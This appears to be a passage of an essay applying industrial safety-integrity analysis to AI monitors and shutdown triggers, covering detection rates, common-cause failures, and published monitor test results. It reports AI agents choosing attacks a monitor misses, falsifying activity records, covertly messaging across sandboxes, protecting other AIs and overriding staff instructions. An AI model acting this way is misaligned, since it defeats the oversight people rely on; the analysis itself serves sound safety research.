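The formula λT/2 describes parts that work for a while and then break. A design fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. If an engineer sets an alarm's limit too high, the alarm will pass every test that checks whether it sounds at that limit. Testing it twice as often does not lower the PFD, and a second alarm of the same design has the same fault. For design faults, IEC 61508 therefore sets requirements for how engineers specify, build, review and test a system, and these become stricter at each higher safety integrity level.

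Many of an AI monitor's misses are probably design faults in this sense. If a classifier has never learned to recognise a certain kind of sabotage, it will miss that kind every time, so its miss rate depends on which events it faces. A monitor that catches every event of type A and none of type B has a miss rate of 10% if one event in ten is of type B. If an agent has a reason to choose only type B, the miss rate rises to 100%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

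Monitors built on language models can also miss at random, flagging a transcript on one run and passing it on the next. Running the monitor again helps with these misses but not with misses that recur on every run.

### The trigger chain as a product

The PFD of a monitored shutdown covers the whole trigger chain, so the chance of stopping a dangerous event is a product:

P(stop) = P(detection in time) × P(timely decision, given detection) × P(working shutdown, given the decision)

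With the figures from the first section, this comes to about 0.80, or 0.81 with a perfect switch. The chain therefore has a PFD of about 0.2, twice the upper limit for SIL 1. A developer that faced one dangerous event a year would fail to contain one about every five years.

Even with a perfect monitor, the chain would fall just short of SIL 1, because slow or mistaken decisions alone account for the one failure in ten that SIL 1 allows. If all three links are equally reliable, each must succeed 96.5% of the time for the chain to reach 90%, and 99.7% for it to reach 99%.

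Because the decision rate is conditional on an alert, developers have to estimate it from alerts like those the monitor really sends. If staff have practised only on blatant cases, a 90% success rate in drills is weak evidence of how they would handle a vague alert at four in the morning.

A monitor cannot detect anything in workloads it doesn't cover, so the product must also include the share of dangerous events that happen where the monitor is running. If that share is 80%, even a perfect chain stops at most 80% of dangerous events.

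### What a clean test record proves

The obvious way to measure a detection rate is to stage dangerous events and count the misses. A clean record proves less than most people expect. If a monitor's true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, testers need enough trials to make a clean record unlikely for any monitor that bad or worse. That means (1 − p)^n has to be no more than 0.05, which gives these numbers:

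| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

To show with 95% confidence that a trigger's miss rate is below a given limit, testers need roughly three divided by that limit in trials, with no misses. A single miss raises the number to 46 trials for a 10% limit and 473 for a 1% limit.

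The trials must be independent. Thirty runs of one attack show how consistently the monitor handles that attack, but they count as far fewer than thirty trials of how well it handles attacks in general. A developer that changes the monitor's instructions or underlying model also needs new evidence that the old results still hold.

Testing alone is impractical for the most critical systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the usual requirement for critical computer-based systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. By the same arithmetic, showing this would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers therefore also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine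 learning at present, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot see in detail how it works.

No such understanding exists for AI monitors, so the evidence that one is reliable comes mostly from test results. The numbers in the table are close to the strongest claims those results can support.

### Staged attacks and real demands

The calculation also assumes that the events staged in the trials resemble the ones the monitor will face. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the kind of dangerous event people worry about most may never have happened.

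Testers can stage only the attacks they think of, and they often use older models to generate the test material. In one of the tests described below, the tool results in the transcripts came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the monitor was meant to watch much newer models. A newer agent could behave more subtly than the models used to generate the test cases.

Testing a monitor on the current agent has a different problem, because the agent may recognise the test. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, says it expects models to recognise staged scenarios as artificial. It considers results from such scenarios not very informative until someone has studied how often this happens and how it affects the model's behaviour. METR was criticising Anthropic's assessment of the model's goals, but the criticism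 also applies to any monitor test in which the agent must choose to misbehave. If the agent behaves well because it suspects a test, testers cannot measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour.

Records of real work avoid both problems, but they contain few dangerous events. The known events are also a biased sample, because they include only those that the monitor or the staff noticed.

Staged attacks can also be harder to detect than real ones, because someone who has studied a monitor for weeks knows much more about its weaknesses than an agent doing ordinary work. A monitor that scores poorly against such an expert may therefore do better in practice, and a good score on simple cases doesn't show that it would do well.

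### Anthropic's forty simulated attacks

Anthropic has published results showing how often its monitors miss attacks. In the most discussed test, a monitor had ten trials at catching each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. According to Axios, it caught only 8 of the attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten.

Axios also reports that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. That probably refers to the 20 attacks that the monitor caught at least once, because the rate per trial must have been lower. Eight attacks account for 80 detections and the other 12 for between one and nine each, so the monitor made between 92 and 188 detections in 400 trials, or 23% to 47%. This lower rate is the relevant one if a monitor reads each piece of work only once.

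The spread of results is as informative as the average. The monitor caught 12 attacks only some of the time, which suggests that chance plays a part in whether it detects them, so more readings would help. If readings are independent and the monitor has a 30% chance of detecting an attack on each one, it has a 97% chance of flagging that attack at least once in ten readings. More readings would probably help little with the 20 attacks it never caught. However, ten trials are too few to be sure about any single attack, because a monitor that detects an attack a quarter of the time will still miss it ten times in a row in about 6% of cases.

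Anthropic gives much better figures in the monitoring appendix of the Opus 4.6 report. The monitor was a prompted copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that read employees' sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For each result, the last column below gives the 95% confidence calculation explained above for clean test records, adjusted for any misses.

| Test material | Cases | Flagged | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
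|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | about 13% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | about 8% |
| Other attacks, from scholars working with Apollo Research | 46 | 98% | about 10% |
| Real sessions that staff edited by hand | 5 | 5 of 5 | about 45% |

Anthropic calls this an early pilot evaluation. The difference from the 40-attack test most likely comes from the attacks. Anthropic describes the second set as simple, and nobody refined the five edited sessions by testing them against a monitor. The set of five is the most realistic of the four sets because its sessions started from real work, but it is also by far the smallest.

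These figures describe only the first step of detection. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model discarded common false alarms, a tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the discarding step, so an attack that the monitor flagged could have been discarded before a person saw it.

The monitor's coverage was also limited. It ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands, for more than 90% of employees. Each time it ran, it read the whole session up to that point, so it often saw earlier actions it had skipped. If the 10% is a random sample, a harmful action followed by 20 more actions has an 89% chance of being seen by the monitor, while one at the end of a session has a 10% chance. Such sampling can be quite good at detecting harmful actions afterwards but poor at stopping them. METR recommended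 raising the coverage to nearly 100%.

### Later results for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published results for the monitors that watched a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, inside the company. These monitors used Opus 4.6. In the current version of the main one, the monitor also reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. It flagged the following shares:

| Test material | Earlier version | Current version |
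|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of hidden side tasks, with the agent reasoning at length | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 runs in which the agent achieved its hidden aim | 70% | 93% |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Attack strategies that a METR employee devised with medium effort | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
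| The best attack strategy that a person devised | about 0% | about 0% |

This monitor's measured detection rate ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the test. The new version looks clearly better on synthetic material. It did slightly worse on the seven real transcripts, but the difference was one transcript, which is too little to establish a decline. On another benchmark, detection fell from 87% to 63% when the same cases appeared in much longer transcripts, which is discouraging for a monitor of agents that work for hours or days.

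Anthropic acknowledges that some strategies could bring detection very low if the model knew of them. It treats these weaknesses roughly as a fixed loss of detection because it considers Mythos Preview unlikely to exploit them competently without being told about them. This view has some support from a test in which models generated the attacks with varying amounts of information about the best strategy. The monitor scored 14 out of 15, so knowing about a weakness did not make it easy to exploit. But that result applies to the models of early 2026, and the test has to be repeated for each stronger model.

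Anthropic also began testing the later steps. Staff put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and the second stage, which discards 95% of the first stage's flags, passed on four of them. This resembles a proof test, since it sends a known danger through the working system and checks whether the warning arrives. However, five cases are very few, and a second stage that misses two-thirds of real attacks could still produce a result this good about one time in twenty. If, for illustration, the first stage caught 94% of attacks and the second passed on 80% of those, 75% would reach a researcher, and fewer if some attacks occurred in traffic outside the monitor's scope.

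In real use, the first stage flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage forwarded neither. Anthropic thinks this is because the second stage focuses on more serious risks. The company regularly adjusts the second-stage filters without measuring how this affects detection, and it had not run attacks designed to beat the whole pipeline. An industrial plant that modified a safety trip and returned it to service untested could no longer count it as protection.

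The monitoring covered more than it had in February, but still did not include reinforcement learning or most evaluations, which had separate, less sensitive monitoring or only logs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company has extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and added a classifier to the riskier training environments.

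### Comparing AI monitors with SIL 1

SIL 1 requires a protective function to work on more than 90% of demands. Taken individually, several of Anthropic's results exceed 90%, and the result for the 37 simple attacks does so with 95% confidence. The results for the 40-attack test and the best human strategy are far below 90%.

The comparison is useful for scale, because SIL 1 is the lowest level the standard recognises and many published monitor scores are close to its 90% limit. But it is flawed in several ways, most of which make the monitors look better than they are. The 90% applies to the whole chain, while the scores cover only detection or its first stage. The 90% must also hold for the demands that occur in real use, and nobody knows what those will be for an AI monitor. Unlike a rising petrol level, a capable agent might also look for the monitor's weak spot.

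Timing matters even more. The Anthropic monitors in these tests work offline, so they review actions after the agent has taken them. An offline monitor used to stop a quick, irreversible act has a PFD close to 1, however well it detects. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise, and relies on this monitoring for actions whose consequences it can reverse and for those where the benefit of catching a misbehaving model outweighs the damage done.

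The assumed frequency of demands could also be wrong. The SIL bands above apply to systems that face at most one demand a year. An agent fleet that produces a dangerous event every week would fall into the standard's category for more frequent demands, and a 90% success rate would leave about five events a year uncontained.

An agent pursuing a harmful aim may need several steps or attempts, and the developer needs to catch only one of them, provided that the early ones do no serious harm. If a monitor has a 50% chance of detecting each of five independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one. But if all five use the same strategy and the monitor cannot recognise it, the chance stays near zero.

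Anthropic's overall safety case doesn't depend on monitoring alone. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. That conclusion can hold even if the monitor is weak, but a shutdown triggered by a weak monitor can't be relied on much as a barrier if the argument about the model's goals is wrong.

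### Measured limits and judgements about intent

Some triggers, such as a spending limit, are far easier to assure. A program adds up an agent's charges and orders a stop at a fixed total. Engineers can check the comparison in the code, test it just below and just above the limit, and repeat the test every night. They can also calculate how much margin to leave for delay. If the agent can spend at most $100 a minute and a stop takes up to five minutes, a trigger at $9,500 keeps the total from exceeding $10,000. A block on network addresses is similar, since a device only has to check whether each destination is on a list.

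A monitor that judges intent has no such margin and no clear boundary to test on both sides. Whether an upload like the one in the speedrun is harmful depends on earlier instructions and what their author meant. Two careful people may disagree, and then it is unclear which of the monitor's verdicts count as misses.

A trigger that has been shown to fire reliably can still monitor the wrong condition. Its value depends on whether it fires when its condition is met and on whether that condition is met when there is danger. If a spending limit fires 99.99% of the time when an agent overspends, but only 5% of dangerous runs involve overspending, it will stop about 5% of dangerous runs. A trigger based on a judgement about intent covers many more kinds of danger, but with much less certainty about each.

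Runtime assurance is an established way to use measurable limits. When a measured quantity nears its limit, a monitor passes control from an advanced controller to a simpler, trusted one. The plant that Winther and Fredriksen describe, which has no separate safety function, works in a similar way. The classic version of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, appeals to engineers because they do not have to verify the advanced controller, however complicated it is.

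The method needs a boundary that instruments can measure, set early enough for the backup to recover. For an aircraft, this can be a minimum height above the ground. Sabotage by an agent that edits code has no comparable boundary, because no instrument measures how close an edit is to causing harm.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, tries to adapt the idea to AI agents by replacing the physical boundary with a list of permissions. Every action with outside consequences must pass a gate, which blocks anything people have not authorised in advance. A separate controller can put the system into a restricted or safe state, and a person must approve the restart. The design is attractive because the gate works without assessing the agent's motives. But Ahn reports no implementation or measured delay, so the proposal is a design to test rather than evidence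 of reliability. It also shifts part of the difficulty to whoever writes the permissions.

Such controls are usually called "guardrails", but an AI guardrail is often a classifier that must first detect the danger, unlike a passive roadside barrier. *New white paper* (2024), the University of York's announcement of *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, asks whether the concept is too simple and turns to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially for general-purpose AI. For a trigger, being specific would mean stating which condition sets it off, which harms produce that condition, and the evidence for both claims.

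Bloomfield and Rushby provide the fullest argument for relying on simple parts. They distinguish two approaches. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the AI itself reliable through training, internal safeguards and automated examination. Under the dependability perspective, they assume that the AI will sometimes fail and surround it with guards that are simpler and easier to verify. If the guards are good enough, developers can have strong assurance in the whole system even though they can say little about the AI inside it. Engineers have used similar methods for years when they had to put commercial software of unknown quality into critical systems.

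By this standard, a kill switch that fires only when a language model flags danger belongs near the trustworthiness end, even though it looks like an external safeguard. The monitor is itself an AI system, and the claim that it will detect danger rests on its training and testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise the main objection, which is that many guards need AI to perceive what is happening. A self-driving car's guard has to recognise other vehicles, and a guard against sabotage in code has to understand code. They therefore see a spectrum between the two approaches and suggest using layers of guards. The first guard may use AI, but simpler or different systems guard it in turn, ending with parts that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

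Guards of this kind also need well-defined safety requirements, because without them nobody can tell when the system has entered an error state. This is probably the more serious condition for AI agents. "Never contact an outside address" is a well-defined requirement, unlike "Do what the operators intended".

A developer can design the containment so that as many harms as possible require crossing a measurable line. In a training run that should have no internet access, any attempt to reach an outside address is a violation whatever the agent intended, so an ordinary network device can provide the trigger. This leaves fewer harms that only the AI monitor can catch. Subtle sabotage of code that the agent is allowed to edit would still be one of them, because writing it crosses no such line. For that harm, the developer can claim only the detection rate that its tests support.

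## Whether the monitor is independent of what it watches

Adding monitors usually helps less than it would if their misses were unrelated, because an event that one monitor misses is often hard for the next to catch too. If each monitor misses one dangerous event in ten and the misses are unrelated, two monitors together miss one in a hundred, and three miss one in a thousand. A similar problem affects a single monitor and the agent it watches. Harm gets through when the agent goes wrong and the monitor fails on the same occasion, so the risk depends on how often the two failures coincide.

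### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" has at least four meanings here, and a safeguard can be independent in one sense but not in another.

Two safeguards have separate equipment if no single breakdown stops both. The two breakers at Salem had separate equipment, since each had its own coil and latch. But they did not have separate designs. They were the same type, so the fault that jammed one was likely to jam the other. Safeguards have separate information if they rely on different measurements. The three alarms on Tank 912 at Buncefield had different set points, but all relied on the same gauge.

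The fourth meaning is freedom from influence, which requires that the system under watch be unable to alter the monitor, the evidence it reads or the handling of its warnings. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an aircraft that lacked this. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and a separate device measured the levels and could raise a low-fuel alarm. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both pumping computers had failed. Both had faults, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send commands to the pumps, but the alarm had no effect because that computer still counted as working.

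Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working pumping computer has better fuel data than the separate device. That motive is sensible, but the design meant that whether anyone received the monitor's warning depended on the condition of the system it monitored.

### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several safeguards fail. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which assumes that all the safeguards fail together in a fixed share β of each one's dangerous failures.

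The channel from the previous section has 0.02 hidden dangerous failures a year, a yearly proof test and an average PFD of 0.01. The plant adds a second channel of the same kind, and either one can trip the plant. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, each channel has 0.018 failures a year of its own, and the pair has 0.002 shared failures a year.

The first group causes a missed demand only if both channels have failed. At a time t after the last test, the chance of that is about (0.018t)², and over the year this averages a third of its final value. The shared failures behave like those of a single channel, so their average is half the final value, as before. The formula that exida, a company specialising in industrial safety systems, gives for this arrangement adds the two parts:

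average PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

With the figures above, this is 0.000108 + 0.001, or about 0.0011. Shared causes account for 90% of the total, although they make up only 10% of each channel's failures. Adding the second channel makes the trip about nine times more reliable, compared with 75 times if there were no shared causes.

A third identical channel would lower the PFD only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, because the shared causes of failure would disable it too. Cutting those causes from 10% to 5% of failures would lower the PFD to about 0.0006. In this example, the money is better spent on making the two existing channels less alike, for instance by having different people maintain them.

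The model is crude because it gives the same shared part whether there are two channels or five, while some real causes disable only a few of them. Industrial plants can also draw on years of maintenance records to estimate β, and AI developers have no such records. Still, it is easy to think of shared causes of failure for two AI monitors. A faulty update could disconnect both from part of the traffic, or the service that delivers transcripts to both could stop.

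### Hard cases

Engineers can find and remove some shared causes like these. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written programs tend to fail together even if their programmers share nothing except the task. They imagine a developer picking each program at random from all those that programmers might write for the job. Some share of these programs would fail on each possible input. If that share differs from one input to another, programs picked independently will fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict.

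The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose that half of all dangerous events are easy and no monitor misses them, while each monitor has a 20% chance of missing any hard event. Each monitor then misses 10% of events overall. Two monitors both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of hard events, or 2% of all events, which is twice the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. If the first monitor misses an event, the event must be hard, so the second has a 20% chance of missing it rather than 10%.

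In general, if θ is the chance that a randomly picked monitor misses a particular event, then

P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, each term is 0.01. The variance is zero, and the monitors fail independently, only if every event that can occur is equally hard. It would be surprising if dangerous behaviour by AI agents met this condition, since some of it is crude and some is subtle.

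The error grows with the number of monitors. In this example, three monitors would all miss 0.4% of events, four times the 0.1% that multiplying their miss rates gives. With five monitors, the true figure is 16 times the calculated one. In a worse case, every monitor catches the same 90% of events and misses the other 10%, so any number of monitors together would still miss 10%.

### Twenty-seven programs

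Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in real software. Knight and Leveson ran the experiment that became the standard evidence, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). It tested N-version programming, in which several people separately write programs to the same specification and the computer follows the majority output.

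Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

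Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in fewer than 130 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failure at the 99% confidence level, by a very wide margin.

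The shared mistakes were ones a careful programmer could make. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved students from both universities, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer had several common faults.

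Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some critics of misdescribing it. They had studied one small problem and concluded only that the method's reliability may be lower than the assumption of independence predicts. Littlewood and Rushby point to favourable experience with Airbus flight-control systems, which use separately designed software and have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure where the designs were diverse.

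### Making designs differ on purpose

If people working separately make the same mistakes, a developer can require them to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written this way and found that joint failure becomes less likely, because cases that are hard under one method may be easy under another. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two sets of hard cases overlap and can be negative. It is negative, for example, if one monitor misses 20% of the first half of events and none of the second, while another does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but they never miss the same event.

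The difference has to affect which inputs each program is likely to get wrong. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied why the programs had failed together and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably not have helped much. Giving two AI monitors slightly different instructions seems like a similarly minor difference. A monitor that reads transcripts and one that reads network traffic differ far more, since an event that leaves few signs in a transcript may be obvious in network traffic.

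Developers usually don't know the covariance in advance, so they have to measure it by running both monitors on the same events and counting how many both miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates the most critical systems need. AI monitors fail far more often than that, so their joint misses are easy to count. In a thousand staged attacks, the two monitors in the example would both miss about 20, compared with 10 if they were independent.

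The question is topical again for ordinary software. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions of the same one. But if one model writes all the versions, they probably have more in common than the 27 students' programs did.

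### A second channel that may be perfect

Multiplying is legitimate without knowing the covariance in one case. Littlewood and Rushby developed the argument from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so one might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

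Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means here that it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs. The claim may be wrong, so they attach a probability to that. If pA is the chance that the main channel A fails on a demand, and pB is the chance that the second channel B is imperfect, then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

For both to fail, A must fail and B must have a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that a faulty B fails every time A does. If pA and pB are known, a failure of A does not make it more likely that B has a fault, because whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand comes or how hard it is. With two ordinary channels, by contrast, a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard and that B will therefore fail on it too.

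In real assessments, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and the same uncertainty can affect both. For example, a team that has misunderstood what the plant needs may get both channels wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that the channels share. Their example uses 1 in 1,000 for pA, 1 in 100 for pB and 1 in 100,000 for C, which gives a PFD of about 1 in 50,000. Half of that comes from C, so even a far better second channel could not bring the PFD below 1 in 100,000.

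For a monitor that watches a working system, the corresponding formula uses rates:

rate of undetected dangerous failures ≤ rate from shared mechanisms + (system's failure rate × chance that the monitor is imperfect)

If an agent would break a certain rule ten times a year, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having an unrelated fault, the monitor would miss an average of 0.01 violations a year because of such faults. Failures with a shared cause, such as a sensor that both the system and its monitor rely on, are counted separately.

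### What such a monitor must be like

The bound applies only to monitors for which a claim of perfection is believable. Littlewood and Rushby expect such a monitor to be extremely simple, with a formal specification and preferably a computer-checked proof that the program meets it. If testing reveals even one critical failure, that disproves the claim and the developer has to replace the whole channel. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, also restricts the product bound to special cases in which the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

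A language-model monitor doesn't qualify. Anthropic's monitors have missed staged attacks, so they are known to be imperfect, and pB, the probability of imperfection, is 1 even if they miss only 10% of attacks. The bound then shows only that the system fails no more often than the main channel, which is true but doesn't count any benefit from the monitor. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks is still useful, but the developer has to show how useful by testing the monitor and the main channel together.

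A program that enforces a spending limit or a device that allows only listed network addresses could qualify. The meter that reports the charges would belong to the shared mechanisms, because even the best possible monitor would miss overspending if the meter read too low.

Even a perfect program may check for the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor ordered a reset, and the instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. Because the monitor did what its designers had specified, Littlewood and Rushby do not count this as a monitor failure. They consider separately how well a rule matches the danger it stands for. That match varies from one occasion to the next, so engineers have to estimate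 it as a reliability and cannot declare it perfect.

### When a better controller weakens its monitor

Developers often test a monitor once and then apply its detection rate to every later model it watches. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli showed in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (SAFECOMP, 2022) that this rate can be badly wrong for a later model. The rate depends on the mix of dangerous situations that arise, and the system being monitored helps to determine that mix.

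Researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car through a town and saved it at five stages of its training. A separate safety monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance and speed of obstacles with a laser sensor and braked in an emergency. The driving network used other sensors, so the monitor was separate in both its design and its information. Each of the five saved versions drove the same 2,400 test scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed each recorded run with the monitor switched on to see whether it would have prevented any crash in that run. They defined coverage as the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

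The fifth controller was the best driver in all four traffic conditions, and the second was always the next best. They compare as follows:

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
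| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavier vehicle traffic, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. The fifth had learned to avoid many situations the monitor handled well, and more of its remaining crashes were kinds the monitor could not prevent. Using the coverage measured with the second controller would have underestimated the fifth's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

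Terrosi and colleagues claim only that this effect exists, so no one making a safety argument can assume that it is rare or impossible. Their monitor made every controller safer, but their cars were very unsafe, and they did not simulate accidents caused by the monitor's own braking.

An example with invented figures shows the same effect for an AI agent. Suppose an agent causes 100 dangerous events a year, 90 crude and 10 subtle. Its monitor catches 90% of the crude events and 10% of the subtle ones, so it misses nine of each and its overall coverage is 82%. A new agent causes only 40 events, 15 crude and 25 subtle. The same monitor now misses 1.5 crude events and 22.5 subtle ones, and its coverage falls to 40%. Although dangerous events have fallen by 60%, the number that get through has risen by a third, from 18 to 24, when a developer relying on the old 82% would have expected about seven.

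Total misses rose because the new agent caused more subtle events than the old one. If it had only stopped causing some of the crude ones, coverage would have fallen but fewer events would have got through. So a drop in coverage is not bad in itself. Developers should worry about an upgrade that brings new kinds of failure, which seems quite possible when a more capable agent gets longer tasks and wider access.

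Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller, which is much more work than testing them separately. They also raise the open question of whether training the controller on the monitor's alerts would make the loss of coverage worse. This matters for AI because if a developer trains an agent to avoid whatever its monitor flags, the behaviour that remains may well be what the monitor does not flag.

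### Monitors from the same model family

In Anthropic's published tests, copies of Claude monitored other Claude models. This arrangement is practical because a developer's own model is often among the most capable available, and using it keeps confidential transcripts inside the company.

But two models from one developer probably share much of their training data and many of their training methods, so they are likely to find the same cases hard, by Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning. Suppose an agent misunderstands its instructions on 1% of tasks, and its monitor would misunderstand 1% of tasks too. If their errors are independent, a misunderstanding gets past the monitor on one task in 10,000. If they misunderstand the same tasks, this happens on one task in 100, and the monitor catches none of the misunderstandings. This could matter in cases like the speedrun, where the agent gave the contest's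 instructions priority over those of OpenAI's staff. A monitor that weighed the two in the same way would not have flagged the upload.

Using a model from another company as the monitor should help, but it is unclear how much, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment attended different universities and still made some of the same mistakes. Testers can measure the benefit by running the same staged attacks past two monitors, one from the watched model's family and one from another family, and counting the attacks that both miss. For guards that need AI to perceive what is happening, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest diversity as one way to reduce the trust placed in each guard.

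An AI monitor might also protect the system it watches, a risk that ordinary software does not pose. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, mention "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. A monitor that behaved this way would fail most often when a report could lead to a shutdown, and adding more monitors with the same tendency would not solve the problem.

Lu and Bengio favour a different design, "Scientist AI", in which a model called the Predictor only estimates the probable consequences of an action, and separate software compares the estimate with safety limits before the action goes ahead. Training does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its predictions, which is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people or hide information. This would give the monitor a different objective from the agent's, a larger difference than a new name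 or developer. But Lu and Bengio do not report how many dangerous actions the design catches, and a Predictor with no incentive to deceive could still make the same unintentional mistakes as the agent.

### Shared infrastructure

Monitors, like the agents they watch, also depend on ordinary computing services. If an agent overloads a machine it shares with its monitor, both may stop. Losing the monitor is safe only if the agent cannot continue without it.

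Shared services can also connect runs that everyone assumes are separate. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, each agent was supposed to work alone, but Lu and Bengio recount that the agents exchanged messages through a service their test environments shared. A monitor that reads each run on its own would struggle to detect this, because the pattern lies in the connection between runs. The service later failed under the load, and when OpenAI rebuilt it, the original messages were lost, along with the evidence they held about the agents.

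A developer can check for such links by listing everything the monitor needs to work, from its power supply to the accounts that give it access, and marking each item that the agent can reach or exhaust. Credentials belong on the list too, since the July 2026 incident exposed some that were used for monitoring. A monitor that runs on its own machines but shares an administrator account with the agent is still open to the agent's influence.

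### Evidence that the agent can affect

An AI agent produces much of the evidence that its monitor reads, whereas the petrol at Buncefield could not change what the gauge reported. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's agents had found ways to make their activity records inaccurate, and that about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. If the records are wrong, even a monitor that reads them well will be misled, and so will any other monitor that reads the same records.

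Lu and Bengio propose monitoring that works entirely outside the agent's control. Copies of the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity flow to the monitor through a one-way channel. The monitor never queries the agent or writes to storage the agent can reach, and its findings go by a separate route to a person or an external control. This makes it harder for the agent to notice the monitor or interfere with it. The copied information can still be false, so the arrangement works best when some of it comes from equipment the agent cannot alter, such as a network device outside the sandbox. The arrangement also does not make the monitor's design independent of the agent's. A language model used as the monitor keeps the same blind spots and still has to interpret text that the agent wrote.

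The chain of thought is evidence that comes entirely from the model being monitored. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. The company replies that chain-of-thought monitoring is only one of several layers.

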